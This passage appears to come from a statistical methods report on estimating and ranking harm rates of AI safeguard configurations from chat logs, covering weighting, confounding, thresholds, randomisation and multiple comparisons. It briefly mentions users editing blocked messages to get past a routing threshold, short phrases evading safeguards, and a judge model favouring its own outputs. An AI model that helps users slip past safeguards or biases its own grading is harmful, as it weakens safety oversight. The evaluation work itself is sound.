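To evaluate a new policy from the log, Landesberg and Narayan weight each logged response by the probability that the new policy would write it, divided by the probability that the logged model would. Each probability is a product over tokens (words or word pieces), so small differences multiply. If the new policy's responses have a log-probability 0.03 higher per token under the new policy than under the logged model, a typical 100-token response is about 20 times as likely under the new policy, and a typical 200-token response is about 400 times as likely.

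The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative as the weighted sample. If the tokens are independent and the log ratios roughly normal, a difference of 0.03 per token reduces the effective sample size to 30% of the actual sample for responses of 20 tokens. It falls to 0.25% at 100 tokens, or about 12 of the 4,961 responses, and to less than one response at 200 tokens. In the worked example, A's true weights of 2.86, 6 and 8 give an effective sample size of 828 from its 1,000 conversations, regardless of reply length.

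The raw weights in the experiment were about as bad as this calculation suggests. The effective sample size was below 1% for the three policies that differed from the logged model. It was 26% for the clone, although every weight should have been exactly one. The hosting service apparently returned probabilities that were too noisy to multiply over hundreds of tokens.

Landesberg and Narayan also blame poor coverage, because only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were of a kind typical of the new policy. But in their formula, low coverage alone raises the lowest achievable standard error by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1, while the full factor is 24 to 61. Most of the increase therefore comes from how unevenly the weights are spread among the relevant responses.

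None of this counts against weights over K configurations. The company estimates C's harm rate from conversations that C actually handled, and the text of a reply affects only the outcome. The weights have to correct for which prompts C received, not for differences between one model's writing and another's. The experiment had a single logged model and no confounded choice between configurations, so it can't show how AIPW or balancing weights would handle one. It does support generating fresh responses where possible, which fits Jin and Syrgkanis's finding that a confounded log added little to a few hundred randomised ratings.

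### When the judge is harder on one configuration

In any comparison that uses automatic judges, a calibration fitted on one model can fail on another. In this experiment, the calibration fitted on the logged model worked for three of the other policies but overrated the deliberately bad one by 0.31. That policy still ranked last, but the same error could have changed the ranking if the gap had been smaller. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini showed a significant bias when it judged its own outputs.

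No weighting method can correct errors in the measured outcome. Suppose an automatic judge replaced the company's reviewers, and it missed a fifth of A's harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 1.5% of C's harmless ones because C's refusals repeat the dangerous request. Even with perfect weights, the estimated harm rates would be 4.1% for A and about 4.6% for C, when the true rates are 5.1% and 3.1%. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the judge against 50 to 200 trusted labels for each configuration.

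### The same principle in training

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies double robustness to training on human preferences. Each record in the data contains a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. A model of people's preferences replaces the outcome model, and the reference policy, the model that wrote the responses, replaces the assignment model. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimate of how often people would prefer a new model's responses converges to the truth if either the preference model or the reference policy is right. Proximal policy optimisation and direct preference optimisation, two widely used training methods, each depend on one of these parts, the first on a model of the reward and the second on the reference policy. Xu and colleagues report that their method outperforms leading alternatives. Its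 weights are again ratios of probabilities for whole responses, so they cap the largest weights.

### What refusals do in real chat logs

The study closest to a comparison of safeguards is Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, which estimated whether a refusal makes users less likely to send another message. The data came from two public collections of conversations with 15 models. For each model, Kireyev compared refused with answered requests among prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. The covariates were the risk score and a 1,024-dimensional embedding of the prompt, and the estimator was cross-fitted AIPW with boosted trees.

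Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. Among near-identical prompts, this randomness works somewhat like an experiment. No router or user picks the treatment, so the assumption of no unrecorded confounding is more plausible here than for router data, where Frauen and colleagues left it open. When a fixed rule assigns the safeguards, a developer comparing them can't rely on this randomness.

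Thirteen comparisons had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, and in six there was no clear effect. Adjustment sometimes changed the estimate greatly. For the model Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal in the raw data, but about 3 points less likely after adjustment. The raw gap was larger because models refuse risky prompts more often, and the people who write them tend to leave earlier anyway.

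Repeated users also made the log much less informative than its size suggests. In a sample of 29,936 GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations from 10,130 users, refusals seemed to raise continuation by 8.2 points. Allowing for repeated users multiplied the standard error by 6.55, giving an interval from −5.9 to 22.2. Treating the conversations as independent would have given a probably misleadingly narrow interval of roughly 6 to 10. The larger standard error corresponds to only about 700 independent conversations, which suggests that a few very active users dominated the sample. In 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal, the user was retrying or escalating the refused request.

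The estimates can't be used to rank the models' safety training, because each compares two arms within one model, on that model's own prompts and users. GPT-4o's refusals lowered the outcome by 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic but by only 2.9 points in a sample enriched with risky prompts, although the model was the same. The effect also shrank across three successive versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points, but part of that decline could come from changes in users and prompts. Comparing the versions would require one target population for all three. Even within each model, the target population is slightly unclear, because Kireyev describes the result as the effect on refused conversations, but the printed formula averages over all risky ones.

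Llama-2-13b-chat, the most cautious model, was among the hardest to study. It refused 68% of risky prompts, and nearly half of those prompts had a fitted refusal propensity above 0.9. Too few comparable prompts received an answer to allow a precise estimate.

### What carries over from medicine and economics

The methods' algebra doesn't depend on the subject, so the results on double robustness, contamination bias and exact balance still hold for AI logs. The general preference for balancing weights over plain logistic weights probably also applies. *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025) recommends entropy balancing over logistic regression because entropy balancing is more robust when the models are slightly wrong, but it bases this recommendation on earlier statistical work, not on text data.

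Entropy balancing may also help when the log doesn't represent the population of interest. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) uses it to reweight data to match a population for which only summary figures are available. For example, a company could reweight a launch-month log to match the average risk score and language mix of later users, without keeping those users' conversations. Entropy balancing remains doubly robust when used this way.

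Text makes balance harder to achieve and to interpret. Matching the average of every number in an embedding also matches the average of every linear function of those numbers, but it may still miss a short phrase that gets past a safeguard, a problem Kireyev also raises. Exact balance is also often impossible. In Kireyev's data for the model Vicuna-13b, 537 of 2,207 risky conversations ended in refusal. Making those 537 represent all 2,207 would require satisfying 1,026 equations with 537 weights, which generally has no solution. The natural alternative is approximate balance with a penalty, and *balnet* (2026) provides software that fits propensities this way. It also describes large-scale balancing as most difficult when there are many observations and many covariates, as there are in logs of prompts.

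The existing tests mostly used common or continuous outcomes, and rare harms differ most from these. Suppose a safeguard handled 50,000 conversations and the rate of harm was 10 in 100,000. The expected number of harmful conversations would be five, with random variation of about 45%. The calibrated weight for A at score 2 was 9 instead of 8, an error of 12.5%, which would hardly matter here. Random variation falls to 12.5% at about 64 harmful conversations, and beyond that the choice of weights becomes the larger concern.

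Labelling errors can matter before then. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would produce 50 false alarms alongside the five real cases, and a random check of 200 conversations would probably contain no harmful ones. Reviewers could instead read every flagged conversation and a random 1% of the rest, weighting each conversation in that random sample by 100. If the judge had caught four of the five harmful conversations, the estimate would be four in 99% of samples and 104 in the other 1%. This is correct on average, but a confidence interval based on the normal approximation would be useless.

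## What if a configuration never met some prompts, or the logs miss a cause of the choice?

Safeguards often follow a fixed rule, so some kinds of prompt never reach some configurations. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the requests that Anthropic diverted to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 were about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but those sessions contain many of the requests that matter most in a safety comparison. We can't learn from ordinary logs how Fable would have answered the diverted requests.

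A longer log doesn't help when a fixed rule keeps a configuration from receiving some prompts, because the propensity is zero for as long as the rule stays in force. If the configuration missed a rare kind of prompt by chance, it will probably receive some eventually.

### When matching averages hides a gap

Suppose a rule had kept A away from score 2, so that A handled only 700 conversations at score 0 and 200 at score 1. An analyst can still find weights that balance the number of conversations and the mean risk score. Each score-0 conversation gets a weight of 1.71 and each score-1 conversation a weight of 14. The weights add up to 4,000 and give a mean score of 0.7, as in the whole log. But the estimated harm rate is (7 · 1.71 + 4 · 14)/4,000 = 1.7%, a third of the true 5.1%.

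The weights reach the right mean score by giving score 1 a share of 70%, although it makes up only 30% of the log. An outcome model that fits a straight line through A's rates of 1% and 2% also gives an average of 1.7%. It predicts 3% at score 2, where the true rate is 20%. AIPW gives the same answer, because the line fits A's data perfectly and leaves no errors to correct. The 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.1%, so the analyst sees no sign of the problem in the output.

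Comparing the share of weight at each score would reveal the problem, since A has 0% of its weight at score 2 instead of 20%. Adding the squared score to the balanced functions would also reveal it. A has only scores of 0 and 1, which equal their squares, so its weighted totals of the score and the squared score must be equal. The log's totals are 2,800 and 4,400, so no weights can match both. A logistic model fitted by maximum likelihood would still return a propensity of about 3% for A at score 2, although the true value is zero.

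Even without further assumptions, the log limits the possible values of A's harm rate. Scores 0 and 1 contribute 1.1 percentage points to the overall rate, and score 2 could contribute anything from 0 to 20, so the rate lies between 1.1% and 21.1%. If the company is willing to assume that A, which has no safeguard, does at least as much harm as C at score 2, the lower limit rises to 3.1%, which is C's overall rate. The company could then conclude that A is no safer than C, but could not estimate the difference between their harm rates.

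### Changing the population

Trimming removes the kinds of case that at least one configuration rarely or never handled. In this example it leaves the 3,200 conversations at scores 0 and 1, where all three configurations have a harm rate of 1.4%. The remaining comparison is valid but useless to the company, because the configurations differ only at score 2.

When propensities are small but not zero, the analyst has to choose a cut-off. Li and Li describe a rule for several arms based on S(X) = Σₖ 1/e(k, X), which is large if any propensity is small. The rule keeps cases with S(X) ≤ α, where α is the largest value that satisfies

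α ≤ 2 · E[S(X) | S(X) ≤ α] / P(S(X) ≤ α).

In the original worked example, S(X) is 11.5, 11.0 and 12.7 at the three scores. Twice its average is 23.2, and all three values are below that, so the rule keeps the whole log.

Li and Li's *generalised overlap weights* reduce the influence of such cases gradually. They set the function h, which describes the target population, to

h(X) = 1 / Σₖ 1/e(k, X).

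Since 1/e(a, X) is one of the terms in the sum, every weight h(X)/e(a, X) lies between 0 and 1. The function h is largest when all K propensities are equal, and it approaches zero when any one of them does. In the original log, the weights change the target only slightly:

| Risk score | Sum of 1/e | h | Share of the log | Share of the new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.52 | 0.087 | 50% | 50% |
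| 1 | 11.00 | 0.091 | 30% | 32% |
| 2 | 12.67 | 0.079 | 20% | 18% |

The harm rates for this target are 4.8% for A, 3.7% for B and 3.0% for C, close to the rates for the whole log. But if A had handled only 1% of the score-2 requests, B 50% and C 49%, the share of score 2 in the new target would drop below 3%, and the gap between A and C would shrink from 2.0 points to about 0.3. A manager who mistook this for the effect on all traffic would conclude that the safeguard hardly matters. Anyone who reports results from these weights should therefore also report the mix of cases the weights produce.

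Among all weights of the form h(X)/e(a, X), these have the smallest total variance across the pairwise contrasts in large samples, if the outcomes are equally noisy in every arm and for all covariate values. Harm doesn't meet this condition, because a yes-or-no outcome varies far more at a rate of 20% than at 1%. Li and Li tested the weights with continuous outcomes, three arms, 1,500 cases and a correct assignment model. With poor overlap, the results for one of the three contrasts over 1,000 simulated data sets were:

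| Weights | Root mean squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| IPW | 1.04 | 79% |
| IPW after trimming | 0.38 | 93% |
| Generalised overlap weights | 0.28 | 95% |

Trimming removed between 19% and 30% of the cases. Li and Li measured each method's error against the true effect in that method's own target population, so overlap weights gave the most precise estimate, but for a different population.

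Their survey data on American health spending show how badly IPW can fail. The sample included 1,446 Asian respondents, but after IPW the group's effective sample size was only 10, because one person had almost a third of the total weight. Trimming raised it to 695, and generalised overlap weights raised it to 1,166.

Balancing weights can sometimes avoid the change of target. *Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated* (Ben-Michael and Keele, 2022) compares them with logistic IPW and overlap weights in three simulation designs, each with two arms and 1,000 cases. In the first two designs, balancing weights were unbiased at every level of overlap, while IPW was often badly biased. In the third, balancing weights worked well when overlap was moderate but became biased when it was very poor. Ben-Michael and Keele recommend switching to overlap weights in that case.

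However, the outcome without treatment was linear in the covariates in all three designs, so balancing the covariate averages was enough, even where the untreated group had few similar cases. A's estimate of 1.7% shows what can happen when the outcome curves upwards in the region without data.

### Comparing requests near a threshold

A fixed rule can allow a comparison if it depends on a continuous score. Suppose the company sends requests to C when a classifier scores them at 0.80 or above, and to A otherwise. Requests scored at 0.79 and 0.81 should be nearly alike except for the configuration that handled them. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

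If 6% of 1,000 requests with scores from 0.78 to 0.80 led to harm under A, and 4% of another 1,000 with scores from 0.80 to 0.82 led to harm under C, the raw difference is 2 points. But the second group is slightly riskier, because its average score is 0.02 higher. If the harm rate rises by 0.25 points for each 0.01 of score, this adds 0.5 points, so C's benefit at the threshold is 2.5 points. Analysts usually fit a line on each side and compare the two lines at the threshold.

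The result applies only to requests with scores near 0.80 and doesn't show how A would do at 0.99. With three or more configurations, you can compare only the two neighbouring ones at each threshold. If A handles scores below 0.5, B handles those from 0.5 to 0.8, and C handles those above 0.8, adding the A–B gap at 0.5 to the B–C gap at 0.8 doesn't give the gap between A and C for any group of requests.

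Users can also undermine the design by changing their requests. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* suggests editing a blocked message and trying again. Persistent users may therefore be more common just below a threshold than just above it. The analyst should use each user's first attempt and the score it received.

### Adding a little randomness

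The company can restore overlap by sending a small random share of high-risk requests to A. If it chose 2%, about 16 of the 800 score-2 requests would reach A, each with a weight of 50. With a true harm rate of 20%, the noise in these 16 outcomes alone would give A's overall rate a standard error of 2 percentage points. Reducing that standard error to half a point would require 256 such conversations, and so a log of about 64,000 conversations.

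We estimate that A would produce about 51 harmful conversations among the 256, compared with about 26 for C. If the extra 25 are unacceptable, the company could generate A's reply without showing it to the user. Reviewers could then judge that reply, but not how the conversation would have continued.

The log should record every configuration's probability of being selected at the time of the draw. If the company raises A's share from 2% to 5% halfway through the month and stores only the model's name, the analyst has to estimate propensities that the company once knew exactly. The log should also record which configuration the draw selected, because users may switch to another one afterwards.

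Randomisation also protects against unrecorded causes of the choice. These can make a log seem to have overlap when the choice follows a fixed rule. According to Anthropic, Fable's safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the user's stored memory. If an analyst's log contains only the typed messages, it may show the same message going sometimes to Fable and sometimes to Opus. An attached file could be causing the switch, and it may also affect whether the answer does harm.

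Users' choices also affect which model answers. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus unless the user changes it back, and users can turn automatic switching off. Opus therefore also answers ordinary follow-up questions, but these come from users who had a request flagged and then chose to stay on Opus.

### One log with two explanations

Hidden confounding could account for every difference between the configurations in the worked example. Suppose that at score 2, 40% of malicious requests and no benign ones lead to harm, whichever configuration handles them. The safeguards then have no effect at all. But malicious users may have heard that A refuses less often and chosen it more, as in this table:

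| Configuration | Conversations at score 2 | Malicious | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 20 | 20% |
| B | 400 | 140 | 56 | 14% |
| C | 300 | 75 | 30 | 10% |

The counts of conversations and harmful conversations match the original log exactly. If this explanation is right, each configuration would produce 150 harmful conversations in 4,000, or 3.75%. An analyst who doesn't know which requests were malicious still gets 5.1%, 3.9% and 3.1%.

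Double robustness doesn't help, even though both models can describe the recorded data perfectly. The outcome model correctly estimates that 20% of A's score-2 conversations were harmful, but the estimator wrongly treats this as the rate A would have had on *all* score-2 requests. Balancing weights fail for the same reason: they give A and C the same share of score-2 conversations, but half of A's are malicious, compared with a quarter of C's.

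### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no hidden confounding with a range of assumptions about its strength. In this example, the false part of the gap between A and C over the whole log is

0.2 · δ · (p_A − p_C).

Here 0.2 is the share of score-2 requests, δ is the amount by which malice raises the harm rate, and p_A and p_C are the malicious shares of A's and C's score-2 conversations. The formula assumes that δ is the same under both configurations. With δ = 40 points, p_A = 50% and p_C = 25%, the false part is 2.0 points, which is the whole estimated gap.

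The analyst can subtract this quantity for other values. The table shows how much of the two-point gap remains, in percentage points:

| p_A − p_C | δ = 20 points | δ = 40 points | δ = 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 15 points | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 25 points | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

A negative value means that C is actually the more harmful configuration. The two-point estimate can stay positive under moderate confounding, but its confidence interval would then include zero. The interval ran from 0.03 to 3.97 points, so a bias of 0.03 points is enough to bring zero into it. With δ = 40 points, the bias is at least that large if A's malicious share is just 0.4 points higher than C's.

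With several configurations, varying the assumed share of malicious users in each arm is better than adjusting each contrast separately. Shares of 50% in A, 35% in B and 25% in C imply false gaps of 1.2 points between A and B and 0.8 between B and C, which sum to the 2.0 between A and C. Separate adjustments could imply an impossible mix of users.

The company can't tell from the table which row is realistic, so it needs evidence about the hidden cause. Reviewers could read 100 opening messages from each of A and C at score 2. If they judged 50 from A and 25 from C to be malicious, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 12 to 38 percentage points. If they labelled all 800, malice would become a recorded covariate, and ordinary weighting would give every configuration its true rate of 3.75%.

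The company can also look for differences that the configurations could not have caused, such as a difference in the share of users warned for abuse before the conversation began. If that share is still higher for A than for C after weighting, the groups probably differ in other ways too. Equal shares are weaker evidence that the groups are alike, because a malicious user may have a new account with no warnings.

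Without any assumption about how the system or users chose configurations, we can only place configuration A's overall rate of harmful conversations between 0.8% and 75.8%. A produced 31 harmful conversations in the 1,000 it handled, and the other 3,000 could all have been harmless or all harmful under A.

### Combining replay with a randomised experiment

The design that Jin and Syrgkanis proposed in May 2026 needs neither a record of the hidden cause nor a guess at its strength, because it combines replayed outputs with scores from a small randomised experiment. Write r(x, m) for the average score that output m receives in context x in the experiment. Their theorem states that the value of model a in context x is

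q(x, a) = the average of r(x, M) over outputs M from replaying a on x.

Averaging q(x, a) over contexts gives the model's overall value.

The scores can't come from the log, as an example shows. Suppose readers who like brevity give a short summary 0.8, other readers give it 0.5, and the two groups are equally common. The correct average is 0.65. If readers who like brevity make up 90% of those who chose the model that wrote the summary, the logged average is 0.77, even though the context and the output are the same. In the experiment, the model each reader gets is unrelated to their tastes, and the output depends only on the context and the model, so a given summary reaches the two groups equally often.

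The result requires several conditions, each of which can fail in practice:

- The experiment must assign models at random. If users can decline the assigned model, the scores may again come from a self-selected group.
- Replay must produce the same distribution of outputs as the live system, and those outputs must be of kinds that could have appeared in the experiment. A missing tool or an outdated search index can break this condition.
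- Users must score a given output in the same way in the experiment and after deployment. They may not if the experiment's feedback form is different.
- Unrecorded user traits must not affect the output once the context and model are fixed, which rules out most multi-turn conversations.
- The model must affect the score only through its output. This fails if users also react to its speed or its name.
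- For overall values, the experiment's contexts must represent the population of interest. If the company excludes high-risk requests from the experiment, the theorem doesn't cover them.

The last condition raises the overlap problem again. We can replay a score-2 request to see what A would write, but we can't use the experiment to score that response if the experiment included no such requests.

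### What the benchmarks found

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six methods once the experiment and replay had made the comparison valid. One used only the experiment, another used only the log, and the other four combined the two. One of these four, which we can call the *pooled* method, fits a single regression to both sources and uses cross-validation on the experiment to choose how much the log influences the fit.

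The summarisation benchmark had 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarising systems. A language model had graded each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four simulated types of user weighted these grades differently. The logs and experiments were samples from this fixed collection, and a simulated rule linked users' types to the systems they chose.

The pooled method did best overall. Across 48 settings, its regret averaged 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting, compared with 7.9% for the log alone and 8.8% for the experiment alone. The confounded log did about as well as the randomised data, so the simulated confounding can't have distorted the recommendations much. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of how these methods handle hidden confounding as strong as in the worked example.

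Small differences in regret are also unreliable. The experiment-only method ignores the log, but with 20 labels its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with 2,000 log entries and 0.0140 in those with 20,000. The 0.0030 difference must come from other variation between the runs. The reported benefit of the log in the smaller runs was only slightly larger, at 0.0042.

The shape of the score mattered more. When Jin and Syrgkanis made the score almost pass-or-fail, average regret rose from 0.0126 to 0.0423 for the pooled method and from 0.0147 to 0.0376 for the experiment-only method, so using the experiment alone worked better. A company measuring harm is closer to this case, because its reviewers also give a yes-or-no verdict.

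They also tested a doubly robust correction to the estimated average value of each system. The correction adds the weighted errors from the experiment, whose propensities are known. The table shows the root mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, with 20,000 log entries:

| Data used to predict scores | 100 labels, direct | 100 labels, corrected | 800 labels, direct | 800 labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
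| Log only | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Log and experiment, pooled | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| Experiment, with features learnt from auxiliary data | 0.023 | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Experiment only | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.060 | 0.080 |

The correction helped the log-only method at both sizes and the pooled method only with 800 labels. It made the other two methods worse at both sizes. With 20 systems, 100 labels is about five per system, and the formula multiplies each error by 20. The correction removes bias but adds noise from those few labels, so it helps only when the bias is larger than the noise. In a separate simulation with strong self-selection and a deliberately poor prediction model, it reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.015 with 3,200 labels.

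The coding benchmark used real software bugs, with one stored fix per bug from each coding agent. The score reflected whether the fix worked, how large and how localised it was, and how closely it addressed the issue. With 2,000 log entries and 100 randomised labels, the best method depended on how much weight the score gave to whether the fix worked.

When that weight was zero, the method with features learnt from auxiliary data had 0.0039 lower regret than the better of the log-only and pooled methods. The two were almost equal at a weight of 0.25, and at full weight the method with learnt features had 0.0415 higher regret. Those features described the form of a fix, and they explained 35% of the variation in the score at zero weight but only 8% at full weight. A company that compresses its prompts and replies into a few features faces the same risk, because features that predict user ratings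 well may contain little information about harm.

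## How can several configurations be ranked without overstating certainty?

A developer who compares enough configurations will find differences that don't exist, even with good overlap and no hidden confounding. Five configurations form ten pairs. If all five were equally good, and their estimates were independent and equally precise, testing every pair at the 5% level would give about a 29% chance of at least one false difference. The chance would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the ten tests were independent, but they are related because each configuration appears in four pairs.

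### Intervals that hold for every pair at once

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of pairs. With ten pairs, each interval needs 99.5% coverage, so it extends 2.81 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. This is valid however the estimates are related, but it makes the intervals wider than necessary because some contrasts tend to be wrong together. For example, A − B and A − C both contain the noise in A's estimate.

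A less conservative method simulates the largest error among all the contrasts. *Causal Inference for Preprocessed Outcomes with an Application to Functional Connectivity* (2026) uses it for many AIPW contrasts. It starts from the case-by-case contributions that also give the ordinary standard errors:

1. For each contrast, subtract the average contribution from every case's contribution.
2. Draw one random number per case from a standard normal distribution, and multiply all of that case's centred contributions by it.
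3. For each contrast, add up the products and divide by √n times the standard deviation of its contributions.
4. Record the largest absolute value across the contrasts.
5. Repeat this thousands of times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values in place of 1.96.

The simulation uses the same random number for a case in every contrast, which preserves the correlations between contrasts. The analyst doesn't have to refit any machine-learning model, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) shows for cross-fitted AIPW. According to the review *High-dimensional Data Bootstrap* (2022), the method can work even when there are far more estimates than cases.

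The simulated multiplier is 2.73 for five independent, equally precise estimates. It is 2.33 for the three contrasts in the worked example, compared with 2.39 from Bonferroni. All figures below are in percentage points.

| Contrast | Estimate | Standard error | Ordinary 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 1.2 | 0.97 | −0.7 to 3.1 | −1.1 to 3.5 |
| B − C | 0.8 | 0.65 | −0.5 to 2.1 | −0.7 to 2.3 |
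| A − C | 2.0 | 1.01 | 0.03 to 3.97 | −0.3 to 4.3 |

With 4,000 conversations, the company can no longer distinguish A from C. If the estimates stayed the same, it would need about 5,500 to do so. It could keep the ordinary interval if it had decided before looking at the results that A − C was the only contrast it cared about.

The simulation fails if a contrast's contributions don't vary. This could happen when two safeguards have no recorded harm and their outcome models predict zero for everyone. The standard error is then zero, even though the true rates are uncertain. Replacing it with an arbitrary small number isn't safe, because the theory doesn't cover that change.

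### The apparent winner looks better than it is

Suppose five configurations all have a true harm rate of 4%, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest of the five estimates will be about 3.4% on average, and its ordinary 95% interval will contain 4% only 88% of the time. This bias, called the winner's curse, arises because a configuration is more likely to rank first when random error makes it look better than it is. The bias is downwards for harm rates and upwards for scores where higher is better.

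*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates two versions of this bias. The estimate can be too optimistic compared with the selected arm's true mean, or compared with the true mean of the best arm. The difference between these two biases is the regret. For example, the selected safeguard might have an estimated harm rate of 3.0% and a true rate of 3.6%, while the best safeguard has a true rate of 3.3%. The estimate is then 0.6 percentage points below the selected safeguard's true rate and 0.3 points below the best safeguard's, so the regret is 0.3 points.

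The simplest remedy is to choose the winner with one part of the log and estimate its harm rate with the rest. This removes the bias but makes both steps less accurate. Across repeated logs like the one in the worked example, the company would correctly pick C as the safest about 88% of the time using all 4,000 conversations, but about 76% of the time using half. The standard error of C's estimated harm rate would rise from 0.50 to 0.71 percentage points. The company can avoid this loss of accuracy by choosing with the full log and estimating the harm rate from a new one, provided that users and prompts haven't changed.

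Swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the results, as in cross-fitting, recovers some precision. But the halves may pick different winners, and the average then doesn't estimate the performance of either one. Empirical Bayes pulls every estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the noise is large relative to the spread between arms. In the worked example it would move C from 3.1% to about 3.4%. But with only three arms, the analyst can't estimate the spread well, and shrinkage can pull the estimate for an arm that really is much better too far towards the average.

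Berman and colleagues compared these and other methods in simulated randomised experiments, mostly with two arms and 20 to 100 people. The uncorrected estimate had the least bias when the arms differed greatly, and cross-fitting had the least when they were similar. An ordinary bootstrap is unreliable near a tie, because a tiny change in the data can change which arm wins. The best way to choose an arm was to pick the one with the best raw estimate from all the data. The company should therefore use the whole log to choose a configuration, then correct the estimate it reports.

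Intervals can also account for selecting the winner. Simultaneous 95% intervals have a 95% probability of containing all five means, so they cover the winner's mean with at least that probability, whichever arm wins. For five means, the Bonferroni correction multiplies the standard error by 2.58. The correction in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) is less conservative because it depends mainly on the winner and its close rivals. Its interval approaches the ordinary one when the other arms are clearly worse.

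This guarantee averages over all the winners that repeated logs might produce. An interval could therefore contain the true value in 95% of all analyses but less often in those that select C. A company that wants to know how safe C is, *given* that it was selected, needs the coverage to hold among the analyses that select C. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides such intervals by adding a little randomness to the selection. A configuration with a better estimate is more likely to win but isn't certain to, and the analyst sets a limit on how much selection quality to give up.

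In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, an older conditional method that always picks the top arms gave intervals 70% longer than theirs when the arms were close, and 19% longer when they were well separated. The theory covers estimates that behave like averages in large samples, as AIPW does when its standard errors are valid and its weights are bounded. They didn't test their method on confounded logs. A safety team may also dislike a method that sometimes doesn't pick the safeguard with the best estimate.

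### Several conversations from one user

The standard errors in the worked example treat conversations as independent, but repeated users can make a log much less informative than its size suggests. In Kireyev's largest sample of risky prompts, 92.9% of 36,410 conversations came from an internet address that appeared more than once. Addresses identify users only roughly, since a household can share one and a person can use several.

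The correction sums the centred AIPW contributions φ of each user's conversations before computing the variance:

SE² = (1/n²) · Σ over users (Σ φ over that user's conversations)².

If a user's contributions are unrelated, the cross-products average to zero and the result is the ordinary standard error. If they are perfectly correlated, each user counts as one observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for evaluation questions that come in groups, and reports that the correction made standard errors on real evaluations up to three times as large.

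Suppose the 4,000 conversations in the worked example came from 400 users with ten conversations each, and any two contributions from the same user had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would be 1 + 9 · 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. Even without a correction for multiple contrasts, the interval for A − C would run from −1.3 to 5.3 points. For simultaneous intervals, the analyst draws one random number per user instead of one per conversation. The approximation works only if there are many users and none accounts for a large share of the log.

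Cross-fitting must keep all of a user's conversations in the same fold. Otherwise the outcome model can memorise a user's habits from some conversations and use them to predict the others, which cross-fitting is meant to prevent. The held-out log used to estimate the winner's value should also contain different users from the log used to choose the winner. If reviewers score every turn, the turns within a conversation are related too, and *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) recommends resampling whole conversations.

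Clustered standard errors widen the interval but don't remove confounding by users. *A Weighting Framework for Clusters as Confounders in Observational Studies* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Keele, 2026) distinguishes balance across the whole sample from balance within each cluster (here, each user). It shows that a common propensity model, with a separate random intercept for each cluster, is designed only to achieve balance across the whole sample.

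Balancing within users would compare a person's conversations under configuration A with the same person's conversations under C. This removes the influence of any stable user trait, recorded or not, but it excludes people who used only one configuration, who may make up most of the log. Another method keeps those people by adjusting for each user's averages, such as their average risk score and how often they chose each configuration, but it needs stronger assumptions about how the covariates and choices are distributed.

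### When earlier results change the assignment

A router may send more traffic to whichever configuration has done best so far. Suppose a model solves half of all problems, and the router tries it once, then a second time only if the first try succeeds. The model's logged average will be 0% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time. The expected average is 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%, because the router stops using the model after a first failure, so later successes can't raise its average.

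Inverse weights based on the true probability at each step can remove this bias, but the usual normal approximation may still fail. Checking the results every day and stopping once they look significant also causes a problem, because an ordinary 95% interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the truth.

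Molitor and Gold (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, a study first released in June 2025, combine confidence sequences with AIPW. They mix any adaptive rule with purely random assignment. With K arms, the probability that case t receives arm a is

δₜ/K + (1 − δₜ) · (the adaptive rule's probability for a),

where δₜ shrinks slowly enough to keep the weights under control. With six arms and δₜ = t^(−0.24), every arm still has at least a 1.8% chance at the 10,000th case.

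One simulation study compared five treatment arms with a control, using Thompson sampling to assign each case to an arm with probability equal to that arm's current chance of being the best. Across 1,000 simulated experiments of 10,000 cases each, the 95% confidence sequences missed the true effect 3.6% to 4.5% of the time, depending on the arm, when the outcome model was right, and 2.7% to 4.0% of the time when it was wrong. These rates apply to one arm at a time. For all five comparisons with the control to hold together with 95% confidence, the Bonferroni correction would require 99% sequences.

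Intervals that allow stopping at any time are wider than ordinary ones. At the sample size where the confidence sequence is most precise, it extends about 3.0 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. Covariate adjustment reduced the width by up to 60% in simulations.

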